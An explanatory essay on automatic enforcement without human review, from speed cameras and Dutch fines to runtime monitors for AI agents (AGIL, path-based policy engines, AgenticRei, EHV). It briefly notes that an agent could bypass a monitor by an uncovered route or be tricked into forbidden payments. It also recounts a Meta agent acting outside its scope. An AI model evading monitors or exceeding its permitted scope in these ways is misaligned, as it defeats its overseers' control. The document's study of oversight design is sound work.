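# Automatic enforcement without human review in AI governance: the case for it and its risks

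## What automatic enforcement is and where a person can stand in it

Automatic enforcement means that a machine detects a breach of a rule and acts on it without a person deciding in between. Examples include bank software that freezes an account on suspicion of fraud and a program that halts an AI system partway through a forbidden command. In AI governance, the subject comes up when governments and companies use AI to apply rules to people, and when developers build software that applies rules to AI. In both settings, the main dispute is whether a person must look at a case before the machine acts on it.

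The parts of an automatic enforcement system are easiest to see in a speed camera. The legal text for New York City's school-zone cameras, the New York State Senate's *Section 1180-B* (2025), describes most of them in detail.

The system starts from a written rule, the posted speed limit. A camera needs a coded form of that rule, a test that a machine can carry out, and this differs slightly from the rule itself. It catches only cars going more than ten miles per hour over the limit, and the owner generally has to pay, whoever was driving. Under the statute, the city must avoid images that identify the driver, so the system relies on the number plate. The monitor is the hardware or software that observes conduct and determines whether someone has broken the rule. Here it is a speed sensor with a camera attached. It must pass a self-test on each day of use, and an independent laboratory must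 check its calibration every year.

When a car trips the sensor, the camera records at least two time-stamped images of its rear, which support a finding that the car was speeding. The intervention, which is whatever the system does about a finding, is a mailed notice demanding up to $50. The city keeps a record of the images, the operator's daily log and the calibration certificate while the case is open. The last stage is the appeal, in which an owner can contest the notice before the city's parking violations bureau and argue, for instance, that the camera was malfunctioning or that the car was on the police's list of stolen vehicles. An owner who does nothing legally admits liability and may owe another $25. New York City counted about 4.9 million of these violations in fiscal 2025.

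This account leaves out that, before the notice goes out, a city technician inspects the images and swears to a certificate of what they show. New York's cameras are therefore not, strictly speaking, automatic enforcement.

*Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party of European data protection authorities, uses speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making. Several large camera programmes, however, include human review. In Queensland, a trained adjudicator checks every detection, according to the Queensland Government's *Camera accuracy and calibration*. In Victoria, according to the Victorian Government, two officers review each case independently and must agree, and then the police must be satisfied too.

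The Dutch case is more striking because of its size. The Netherlands issued 7,913,692 traffic fines in 2024, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Number of traffic fines down half a million in 2024* (2025). *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025), an evaluation of the Dutch traffic-fines law, reports that machines detect about 75% of the breaches, yet officers still examine every camera photograph by hand. High volume alone therefore does not force a government to give up human review, at least when the question is as simple as whether a photograph shows an offence. But the officer's decision is narrow, because a computer fills in the standard amount and nobody has to ask whether the driver was to blame.

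Much of what is called automated enforcement also stops well short of a penalty. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a draft recommendation to federal agencies, lists the tasks that agencies are considering for algorithms: monitoring compliance, spotting possible breaches, choosing whom to inspect or audit, and gathering evidence. In all of these, the algorithm provides information and an official acts on it. The draft recommends that agencies consider how far a tool would shift the power to decide from staff to software. Automated detection becomes automatic enforcement when that power shifts to the software.

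### Where a person can decide

Without the technician, the New York system would be fully automatic, but legislators would still have chosen its ten-mile margin and $50 cap. When people only set the rules in advance, the system is cheap and quick, and it treats like cases alike. According to *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of automated decisions in Dutch public law, the main Dutch users of this arrangement are agencies that issue decisions in bulk, such as the tax administration.

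This arrangement misses cases that nobody anticipated. Dutch law requires owners to insure their registered vehicles, and the vehicle authority checks by comparing one register with another. De Wilde and Nauta describe how people who had not told the authority that their car had been scrapped, or that their moped lay in pieces in a shed, used to get a new fine every three months. Every finding against them was correct under the rule, but unpaid fines grew into enormous debts, and some people went to jail over them. The authority now sends warnings and imposes this fine only twice a year, and its staff phone or write to people whose fines are piling up.

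Prior review, in which a person examines the case before the intervention takes effect, could catch both a faulty reading and a moped in a shed. Mistakes caught at this stage don't harm the accused, because the intervention hasn't happened yet. But prior review takes staff time on every case, including the obvious ones, and it causes delay, which may be harmless for a speeding fine and ruinous for a cyberattack. It also works only if the reviewer can refuse. The IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, which summarizes a draft of the European guidelines, reports that rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision". An accountable decision point goes slightly further by requiring a named person or body who decides, can refuse, and must answer for the choice.

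A system can require human review before some outcomes and not others. The Dutch rent allowance system, one of the cases in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), pays automatically if an application meets all the conditions. If the application fails a condition or the answer is unclear, an official decides. Only a person can refuse an application, so officials spend their time on the cases where a mistake would leave someone without money.

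A person can also supervise the system while it acts, with the power to stop it. For example, a monitor might begin shutting down a company's AI agents one after another, while an engineer on duty gets an alert and can cancel the remaining shutdowns. This keeps most of the machine's speed, but it works only if the intervention lasts longer than the engineer takes to notice and understand it. An engineer couldn't stop a deletion that takes a tenth of a second.

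Later review comes after the intervention, usually on appeal. It scales well because people review only contested cases, but the affected person bears the penalty or the worry first and must do the work of objecting. According to de Wilde and Nauta, people appealed against just over 6% of Dutch traffic fines in 2023, and a third of those appeals ended in annulment. These figures don't give an error rate. Some owners win because they had sold the car or rented it out, which isn't a camera error, and many people with a good case presumably pay because appealing is more trouble than the fine.

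### Holds, sanctions and mistakes

The value of later review depends on how much it can undo. A hold, such as a freeze on a suspicious payment, is temporary, and someone is meant to lift or confirm it later. A sanction is final and imposes a loss, such as a ban, a fine or a debt.

Whether an intervention is a hold or a sanction does not determine whether it can be reversed. A $50 fine is a sanction, but a city can refund it in full. Freezing a bank account for a fortnight is only a hold, but if the customer misses the rent and loses the flat, unfreezing the money does not bring the flat back. Engstrom and Ho (2019) make a related point about American regulators in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*: defending oneself against an enforcement action is costly even for those who are eventually vindicated. In software, an administrator can restore a quarantined file but may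 have no way to recover a deleted one. A hold also becomes a sanction in effect if nobody reviews it.

Monitors make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a finding of breach where there was none, and a false negative is a breach that the monitor misses. Precision is the share of a monitor's findings of breach that are correct. Dutch News' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reported that the Dutch privacy regulator had calculated that one in ten parking fines from camera cars that scan number plates was unjustified, so that system's precision is about 90%. Precision depends on how common breaches are as well as on how good the monitor is, and it doesn't measure how many breaches the monitor misses.

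False negatives are hard to count because a driver whom the camera missed will not complain, as one with an undeserved fine may. Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies have people decide a random set of cases by hand, as a benchmark for the machine. This would expose false negatives too, provided the set included cases that the machine had let pass.

Designers can usually reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives, or the reverse. New York's legislature chose a margin of ten miles per hour, which protects drivers from small measurement errors but also accepts false negatives, since drivers going eight miles per hour over are still breaking the speed limit.

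### From cameras to AI agents

The idea that a technical system can govern conduct without anyone deciding to enforce a rule predates present-day AI. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that law, social norms, markets, and architecture all regulate what people do. Architecture here means how the place people are in is built, and online that is software. If a chat service caps the number of people in a room, nobody has to forbid or punish a larger meeting, because the extra person cannot get in. This gives programmers a power that closely resembles a legislature's, and Lessig wanted the public to notice who was using it and for what.

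A speed camera leaves drivers free to speed and fines them afterwards, so it works largely because they expect to be fined. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program*, the average camera site in the city produced 123 notices a day in 2014 and fewer than ten in 2022. That fall is consistent with drivers learning to slow down, though some of it may reflect newer cameras on quieter streets. An engine device that made speeding impossible would go further, because it would be architecture in Lessig's sense and a step towards perfect enforcement, in which hardly any breach goes undetected or unprevented.

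For years, software could enforce only rules that a programmer could state exactly, such as a headcount limit or a password requirement. Machine learning loosened that restriction. A monitor built on a language model can take a rule in ordinary English, such as a ban on sharing customers' private data, and estimate whether a message breaks it, though the estimate can be wrong in ways that a headcount cannot.

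The same technology produced a new kind of target for enforcement, the AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It may run commands, send e-mails and spend money for hours. Runtime enforcement checks those actions against rules while the agent runs and stops any that break them. The agent and the system checking it are both software, and a person may never see the case.

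That leaves two settings that debates about automatic enforcement often mix up, AI that enforces rules against people and monitors that enforce rules against AI systems. When a welfare agency wrongly accuses someone of fraud, that person may lose the income they live on and then has to prove their innocence. They have a claim to reasons and a hearing, but the agency may not honour it. Missing one speeder usually does little harm. With an AI agent, a miss is often worse than a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly blocks a command, the agent is delayed but can ask for permission or try another route. A harmful command that the monitor misses might wipe a company's records within seconds, and every copy of the same model may share the fault that led to it. A designer of agent monitors can therefore sensibly accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while a designer of fines should lean towards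 letting doubtful cases go.

This holds only roughly. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and if the monitor wrongly stops one in twenty, its owners will be tempted to switch it off. There is also usually a person behind the agent, so if the agent was reordering a patient's medicine, the block harms the patient. And if the monitor responds to a suspicious request by banning the customer who typed it, it is sanctioning a person, which belongs to the other setting. Still, the settings differ enough that a good record of blocking agents' commands is weak evidence for fining people by machine, and a welfare scandal is weak evidence against automatically stopping an AI agent. Someone can support instant blocking for agents and prior review for benefit claimants without contradiction.

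There are three positions on where the person should stand. The first is that the machine should act on its finding at once, with people writing the rules beforehand and hearing appeals afterwards. The second is that an accountable person should decide before any intervention takes effect. The third is a compromise in which the machine can impose holds by itself, but only a person can impose sanctions.

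## The case for letting the machine act first

Two groups of people argue that a machine should act at once on what it finds. Engineers who build controls for AI agents worry that a person will react too late. Some scholars of administrative law think that officials are slow and inconsistent, and that a well-tested program could treat people more fairly. Their reasons combine into one argument:

1. Violations happen faster than people can respond to them.
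2. There are too many cases for people to review.
3. People decide like cases differently, and a machine does not.
4. Enforcement that is nearly certain deters better than enforcement that is rare and severe.
5. Automatic action leaves a complete record of what happened and why.
6. The machine should therefore act on its finding at once, while people write the rules beforehand and hear appeals afterwards.

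Speed and consistency are reasons to let a machine decide instead of a person. Volume is a reason to focus people's attention on fewer cases. Deterrence and record-keeping are reasons to automate detection and logging, but a person could still decide every case.

### How far each premise goes

The premise that people are too slow to step in is easiest to accept in the case of an attack. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a security company's report of an intruder moving between computers within 27 seconds. Nobody can notice an alert, judge it, get permission and cut off access in that time. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) makes the same case about companies' own software, arguing that groups of AI agents communicate too fast for people to keep up.

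Unlike an attacker, an AI agent can be made to wait for permission. If a company's agent is about to send a payment, the software can hold it until someone has looked at it. The delay may cost money, but the payment does no damage in the meantime. Speed is therefore a strong reason to let a machine stop an action without asking, but a much weaker reason to let it approve a risky action or impose a final penalty, since neither usually has to happen within seconds.

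A queue can be too long even when no single case is urgent. In early 2022, the American tax authority had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to work through them, according to *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), an essay in The Regulatory Review by the law professor Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai. With AI agents, the queue grows each time a company adds one. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) expect a fleet of agents to produce more approval requests than people can meaningfully review. They doubt that reviewers with a lot of context to read and little time do more than rubber-stamp the requests. Gartner (2026) also warns of this "approval fatigue".

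Whether there are too many cases for people to review depends on how long each case takes as well as how many there are. Dutch officers look at millions of traffic photographs a year, presumably because each one takes only a moment. An AI agent's task can run to thousands of steps, and judging it takes far longer. Even when people can't review every case, a company can have them review a carefully chosen sample.

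The evidence for the consistency premise comes mostly from courts and agencies. *Governing by Algorithm* (Sunstein, 2022) uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation in people's judgements, as when two officials reach opposite results on the same file. An algorithm that always gives the same output for the same input has no noise. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes research by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared an algorithm with judges deciding on bail. The strictest judges were strict with everyone, including defendants who posed little risk. If they had been strict only with the riskiest defendants, they could have prevented 75.8% more crime while jailing the same number of people, or prevented the same amount of crime while jailing only 48.2% as many.

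The argument from consistency, unlike the argument from speed, is an objection to human judgement itself. An official who can overrule the machine reintroduces variation between decisions, so someone who cared only about consistency would limit that power too. But a consistent machine also repeats its mistakes, as the Dutch vehicle authority's register check did when it fined the owners of scrapped cars. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination when their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, already reflect it. A monitor built on a language model may not even be consistent, since it can judge the same message differently on two occasions.

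The deterrence premise goes back at least to Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which argued that a mild but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that people hope to escape. By that reasoning, a certain $50 fine deters a speeding driver more than a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine, even though the two cost the same on average. If Beccaria is right, automatic enforcement lets a government keep its fines small. The fall in notices at New York's speed cameras fits this, but the sensor makes a notice likely there, and a technician still checks the images before the notice goes out. The premise hardly matters for AI agents, because a monitor that blocks a command prevents the breach without having to deter anyone.

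The last premise is that automatic enforcement leaves a fuller record. Software that checks an action can store what the agent had done, what it was about to do, which rule applied and what the result was, without extra work. Officials rarely record as much about their decisions. But the same software can log a person's approval just as easily, and the log is complete only for conduct that passes through the monitor. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey in which organisations actively monitored only 47.1% of their deployed agents.

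### The legal defence

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) concludes that American agencies could often lawfully let machine-learning systems make decisions that deprive people of money or rights, even with no official deciding the individual case.

Their argument relies on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure when the government takes something from a person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing in person before officials ended someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed officials to stop disability benefits after reviewing paperwork alone. It also told courts to decide such questions by weighing how much the person could lose, the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

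Automation doesn't change how much a person stands to lose. It can save a large programme a lot of money by avoiding hearings, which counts in its favour. Coglianese and Lehr think a machine also has an advantage on the risk of error, because its designers can measure its error rate on test cases before anyone uses it. In *Mathews*, the Court found a 3.3% reversal rate on appeal low enough to do without a hearing. Another court accepted 4.4%. Courts have objected to rates of 50% and above but disagreed about those in between, with one calling 18.96% "slight" and another treating 11.67% as high. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that an algorithm with an error rate below 5% would probably pass.

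That figure has two problems. As Coglianese and Lehr themselves point out, a reversal rate, like the Dutch appeal figures, leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, whereas a test of an algorithm counts them. An algorithm could therefore have a higher measured error rate than an official and still make fewer mistakes. The other problem is scale. A 5% error rate across the Netherlands' 7.9 million annual traffic fines would mean almost 400,000 wrong fines a year. This may be tolerable for small, refundable fines, but it would be a disaster if each mistake stopped someone's income. Coglianese and Lehr accept that *Goldberg* might still rule out machine decisions about state welfare benefits.

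They also propose a delay between the algorithm's finding and the loss, during which the person can ask for a hearing. They suggest it mainly so that an agency can learn, perhaps during a pilot, how often people would win those hearings. But anyone who asks in time would, in effect, get a review before the loss.

A hearing helps only if the person can challenge the finding. Coglianese and Lehr admit that it is seldom easy to tell why a machine-learning system made a particular prediction, and that most claimants and their lawyers lack the statistical knowledge to investigate. They recommend that agencies bring in neutral experts. Their later article, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), argues that government by algorithm can meet legal and public demands for transparency. A court may accept an explanation of an algorithm's purpose and basic design, but a claimant can't learn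 from it which entry in the file was wrong.

People would also keep control of the rules. Designers of a machine-learning system have to state its goal mathematically, and they can often set the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Coglianese and Lehr note that this turns a moral judgement into a number, and they ask who in an agency should choose that number. They expect that the most important regulatory decisions can't be expressed mathematically at all, so their defence applies mainly to routine ones.

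*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that officials are already forgetful, tired and biased, so a machine should be judged by whether it would do better. The law professor Aziz Huq reached a similar view in an article summarized in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq examined several justifications for a right to a human decision, found each inadequate, and proposed a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

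This standard is fair but demanding. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to have clear goals and current data, and to check that a system improves on the existing process before they rely on it. Their argument therefore supports automatic enforcement only where someone has done that testing. The comparison also allows for a machine and a person working together, which might do better than either alone.

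### Guardian agents and AGIL

The engineering proposals start from the fact that an AI agent's model chooses its actions while it runs, so an engineer can't find them all by reading the code, as they could with the calls a conventional service makes. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that whether an action is acceptable therefore has to be judged at runtime too, just before the action takes effect.

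Gartner uses the name "guardian agents" for AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Its 2025 announcement describes three uses: reviewers check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use, monitors track what agents do so that a person or another AI can follow up, and protectors, the only ones that enforce anything automatically, adjust or block actions during operation. Gartner predicted that guardian agents would make up 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the firm published its first guide to the guardian-agent market in February 2026. Both the prediction and the guide show commercial interest but provide little evidence about whether the products work.

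Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe a protector in more detail. Their Adaptive Governance Intelligence Layer, or AGIL, is a design for software that would watch all of a company's AI use and enforce its policies. It has five layers:

1. A discovery engine scans network traffic, browser extensions and account permissions for AI tools, including "shadow AI" that employees use without approval.
2. A risk classifier scores each interaction for sensitive data, likely false statements, unusual behaviour and actions outside an agent's permitted scope.
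3. An enforcement gateway sits between the AI systems and the company's data and tools, where it can remove information, block actions, filter output or limit how often a system runs.
4. An attestation engine writes a signed record of every decision and links each entry to the one before, so that an auditor can detect later tampering.
5. A policy layer uses machine learning to analyse those records and recommend changes, for instance to a rule that produces too many false positives.

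Suppose an agent tries to send a spreadsheet of customer details to an outside AI service. In the intercept stage, AGIL would capture the request before it left the company and note its source, destination and contents. In the classify stage, the four risk tests would run at the same time, and the one for sensitive data would presumably give a high score. In the enforce stage, the gateway would permit the transfer, modify it by removing the names, deny it with a reason code, or escalate it. In the record stage, the attestation engine would log all of these steps. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi want the whole process to take less than a tenth of a second for a standard interaction.

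In AGIL, "escalate" means that the system pauses an ambiguous case until a person has reviewed it. This review doesn't catch errors that the software makes with high confidence, because nobody would see those cases before the system acts.

AGIL is untested. Nobody has built a prototype, and its speed target is based on the performance of existing network software. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi worked through three real incidents on paper. In one, an AI agent inside Meta posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum, and engineers ended up with access to systems they were not authorised to see. They estimate that AGIL would have stopped the post in under a second because it was outside the agent's scope. They estimate that AGIL would have taken up to five minutes to stop another attack, in which criminals hid malicious code in a popular AI software package. That is much faster than what happened,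 since the real attackers collected passwords for hours. But five minutes is about ten times as long as the 27 seconds they use to show that people are too slow.

The plan for introducing AGIL is cautious. For the first three months, AGIL would only take an inventory, and for the next three it would log what it would have decided but block nothing. It would then start blocking automatically, beginning with high-risk systems. Authorised people would set the policies, thresholds and exceptions throughout. Elsewhere, though, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite research on "autonomous policy adjustment" as a model for the fifth layer. If that layer changed the rules by itself, people would lose their part in writing the rules as well as in applying them.

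### Judging an action by what came before it

AGIL's gateway mostly examines one interaction at a time. Kaptein and colleagues argue that this misses many of the violations companies care about, because these occur across a sequence of actions. They represent an agent's work as a path, a list of steps each with a type, an input and an output. A step might be a call to a language model, the use of a tool such as a database, or a handover to another agent.

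Before each new step, a policy calculates a number:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk level. P is the path so far, and s\* is the proposed next step. Σ is information shared across all the company's agents, such as which of them have opened confidential files. The result is the probability that taking the step would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the calculation to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. This provides the consistency that defenders of automation promise and lets an auditor reproduce any decision.

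More familiar controls use less of this information. An instruction in an agent's prompt, such as "never e-mail customer data", makes a violation less likely but cannot stop one. Ordinary access control can stop an action, but its decision usually depends only on who the agent is and what type of action it proposes. Because it does not use P, it cannot detect when an agent that is allowed to read a database and send e-mail is about to combine the two in a harmful way.

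Take an agent preparing a quarterly report. Company rules let it read the deals database, look up competitors' prices on the web and e-mail people outside the company. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies gives every data source a sensitivity level. When the agent is about to send something outside the company, the policy takes the highest level among the sources the agent has accessed and divides it by the scale's maximum. Suppose the scale runs to 10, the deals database has level 8, and the company blocks anything that scores 0.7 or more.

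- If the agent reads only a public price list with level 1 and then sends the e-mail, the score is 0.1 and the e-mail goes out.
- If it reads the deals database and then sends the e-mail, the score is 0.8 and the engine blocks it.
- If it sends the e-mail before it has read anything sensitive, the score is 0, and it can read the database afterwards.

The last two cases differ only in the order of their steps. A check on each step alone would have let both through. But the rule is crude because it doesn't depend on whether the e-mail contains anything from the database. An agent that read about a deal and then e-mailed a caterer to order lunch would also score 0.8, a false positive.

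When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores into the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Two policies that score 0.2 and 0.3 combine to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. Twenty policies that each score only 0.05 combine to about 0.64, which could be enough to stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula is exact only if the risks are independent. Several policies about the same e-mail will often overlap, which makes the combined score too high.

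The engine then lets the step pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers", which means pausing so that the software can give the agent a hint, alert someone or request approval. The company sets the thresholds. Kaptein and colleagues describe the company's goal as getting as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a chosen limit. If the goal were only to limit violations, the best policy would be to block everything.

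All this requires the engine to check a step before it happens. A company can instead run the same policies on its logs afterwards. That helps it to investigate, raise alarms and improve its rules, but it can't stop the e-mail from being sent. Checking logs may be the only option when the agent runs on another company's service that supplies logs but doesn't let the company intercept actions. Checking beforehand also has weaknesses. If the engine fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run unsupervised. An agent that can write and run code might also send the e-mail by a route that the engine doesn't cover.

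Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one possible step in an agent's path. A policy can give any outside action by a high-risk agent a score of 1 until the path includes an approval, which the engine checks like any other fact. They say that routing every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Europe's rules on human oversight but defeat their purpose.

Their article reports no experiments. It describes an engine from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The engine's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such steps would break the rule.

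### Duties and exceptions

Most enforcement software can only allow or refuse an action, but real rules are more complicated. A company may let an employee install a program provided they tell the security department, or forbid an export unless a particular official has agreed. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AgenticRei that can express such rules. "Deontic" refers to the logic of what someone may, must or must not do. The system has permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. It also has rules for deciding which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

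One of their examples is an agent that makes payments for a company:

- A prohibition stops it from making high-value payments by itself.
- A permission overrides the prohibition if the agent presents an approval issued by the treasury authority that the policy names.
- An obligation requires it to file a report with the financial authorities after such a payment.
- A dispensation removes that duty when the recipient belongs to a legally exempt class.

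AgenticRei intercepts each action an agent attempts, reduces it to who is doing what to which thing, and checks it against the rules. It refuses any action the rules don't explicitly permit, and refuses every action if the rule engine crashes or takes too long. The language model has no part in the decision, so if someone tricks the agent into attempting a forbidden payment, the payment is still refused.

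The obligations show a general limit of automatic enforcement. Software can't prevent an omission the way it can block an action. When AgenticRei permits a payment, it attaches the reporting duty to the result, sets a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes, but the agent may still not file the report. Joshi and colleagues describe this as monitoring and later audit, and are working on automating more of it.

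They have built an early prototype. In preliminary tests on one computer, it made each decision in less than ten milliseconds, which is fast enough for an agent to wait for. The prototype only simulates verifying approvals, so the tests don't show whether it could reject a forged one.

### Rules built into the output

A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes enforcing rules as the model writes each token, so that it could not even write down a forbidden action.

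At each step, the model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A token with score L gets a probability proportional to e^L. EHV would translate a policy into a formal grammar that determines which tokens may come next, and would set the score of every other token to minus infinity. Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, the model could never generate those tokens.

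In Sharma's example, a regulator has just cut the maximum dose of vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. If a model about to write the dose gives "1.5" a score of 3, "0.75" a score of 1 and "0.5" a score of 0, it would write "1.5" about 84% of the time. With the new rule in place, the probability of "1.5" is zero, so the model writes "0.75" about 73% of the time and "0.5" the rest of the time.

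This is close to the engine device from the speeding example, which makes the offence impossible and so leaves no breach for anyone to review. But it covers only what the grammar can express. A dose of 0.75 can be within the limit and still dangerous because of another drug the patient takes. Sharma acknowledges that EHV would let such a recommendation through and sign it into the audit trail as compliant. For cases that need clinical judgement, EHV has an "escalate" result that passes the decision to a person.

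Sharma's main argument for the design is speed. If a hospital network takes 14 days to put a new rule into practice, and 5,000 AI systems each make 100 recommendations an hour, they will make 168 million recommendations under the old rule. If 0.03% of those broke the new limit, 50,400 would be potentially toxic. This is a good argument for sending rule changes to machines quickly. It has little to do with removing people from individual decisions, because a doctor could check each dose against a rule that arrived in a second.

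EHV is also largely untested. Sharma checked a simplified model of its logic and found no way for a forbidden action to get through, but that model had only three possible actions and 324 distinct states. Nobody has measured whether EHV meets its target of less than a millisecond per check.

### How much human review the proposals remove

The table compares what each system would decide alone with what it would leave to people.

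| Proposal | What the software decides alone | What people still decide | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian agents of the protector type | Adjusting or blocking actions during operation | Exceptions, and general results afterwards | Market forecasts |
| AGIL | Permitting, modifying or denying an interaction | Ambiguous cases, policies and thresholds | No prototype |
| Kaptein and colleagues' policy engine | Passing or blocking a step, or giving the agent a hint | Any approval that a policy requires, thresholds and the risk budget | A product in development, with uncalibrated scores |
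| AgenticRei | Permitting or refusing an action | Approvals for exceptions such as large payments | An early prototype |
| EHV | Which tokens a model can produce | Escalated cases and the content of the rules | A small formal model |

EHV would remove the most review in the cases that its grammar covers, because the forbidden output never appears. AgenticRei's payment policy would remove the least review where the stakes are highest, because large payments need the treasury's approval. The other systems fall in between, depending on how a company sets them up. Gartner likewise recommends that people approve every action of some agents, but review only exceptions, logs and overall results for the most autonomous ones.

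Related designs also involve people in some decisions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) would send a case to a person when the risk is significant or the consequences are hard to reverse. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, include human approval among the conditions a policy can attach to a decision. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, add an automatic check after human approval, to catch approvals that have gone out of date. If a manager approves a payment in the morning and the supplier's bank details change at noon, their system would cancel the approval before the money leaves.

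So the engineers' proposals are more moderate than the argument for letting the machine act first, because they mostly remove prior review from cases the software treats as clear. But they are also weaker on later review, which that argument relies on to correct mistakes. For example, AGIL would give a reason code with each refusal and log any override, but Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe no way for a blocked employee to appeal.

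The reviewers' workload depends mainly on how many cases the software escalates. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and the software escalates 1% of them, people must review 1,000 cases. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day, enough for more than six full-time reviewers. At 0.1%, one person could do it in five hours. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi list six targets for judging AGIL, including how much of a company's AI it finds and how quickly an auditor can retrieve a record. They don't include a target for the share of cases escalated or the rate of false positives.

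That share can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent as an adviser and then gradually relax its confirmation requirements, until it acts alone under controls meant for a cautious trial. They call this "authority creep". In AgenticRei, the threshold for human approval is part of the written policy, so raising it is a policy change that can be audited. How to formally require a junior team to get a senior authority's consent before such a change is still an open problem.

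## The case for an accountable human decision

Others argue that an accountable person should decide before any intervention takes effect. Most of them are legal scholars, and they give four reasons. People should be able to answer an accusation before they lose something. Someone must be able to make exceptions when a rule fits a case badly. People deserve to be judged by someone who can understand and answer them. And a society that catches every breach loses one of its ways of correcting bad laws.

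Each reason for requiring a human decision can be tested by asking whether it would still hold if the monitor never made a mistake about whether someone had broken the rule as written. Better engineering could eventually answer the reasons that wouldn't hold, but greater accuracy won't answer the rest.

### A hearing before the loss

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron examined the computer systems that agencies used to end welfare benefits, pursue parents for child support and keep people off planes. Due process gives people facing such losses a right to notice and some chance to be heard. The notice has to explain what the agency plans to decide, what evidence it has and how it will reach its decision, because people need to understand the case against them to answer it.

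Many of the systems failed at this first step. Two, in California and Texas, ended people's benefits without warning. Some people whom a federal system wrongly listed as owing child support never received notice of the supposed debt. Others got a notice that barely explained the decision. In Colorado and Texas, the software kept no record of the facts and rules it had applied, so officials had little basis for explaining its decisions. Software keeps such a record only if someone designs it to, and Citron wants the law to require this.

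Citron argues that agencies should offer a hearing before they act, even if they can repay people afterwards, because programming mistakes happen all the time and agencies can foresee them. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), where prison guards had lost goods that a prisoner ordered by mail, the Supreme Court accepted a later remedy because the state could not have foreseen the mistake. Citron seems right about welfare, at least, since a payment that arrives months late doesn't help people buy food when they need it.

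Citron also doubts that an ordinary hearing is enough. Hearing officers tend to trust computers, and a claimant may need an expert to show that the code is wrong. A court applying the *Mathews* test would probably not require an expert, because the expert costs far more than one claimant stands to lose. Citron thinks this comparison leaves out most of the benefit. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to find a fault that has cost one claimant $2,000. The expert costs 20 times what that claimant stands to lose. But if the same fault would have cut off 500 people, correcting it saves $1 million, and nobody has to pay for the correction again. In older cases, the expense recurred with each hearing. When the Supreme Court refused full hearings to suspended pupils in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), it worried that schools would have to pay for a new hearing every time.

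Complaints also reveal mistakes that an agency has little reason to look for. Citron notes that officials may well study and fix a no-fly list's algorithm after it misses a terrorist, but probably won't after it flags a four-year-old. If an agency corrects only its false negatives, its system will flag people more and more readily.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that human review makes decisions more accurate overall. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was found only when one conscientious person checked. Huq finds the case troubling, but he points out that people whom the machine had correctly turned down would also appeal, and some of them would win. Money and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the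 case.

Suppose a housing agency's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 50 appeal, along with 120 of the people it correctly refused, and the reviewers judge 80% of the appeals in each group correctly. They reverse 24 wrongful refusals but wrongly accept 24 other people, so the agency makes 50 mistakes with or without the appeals.

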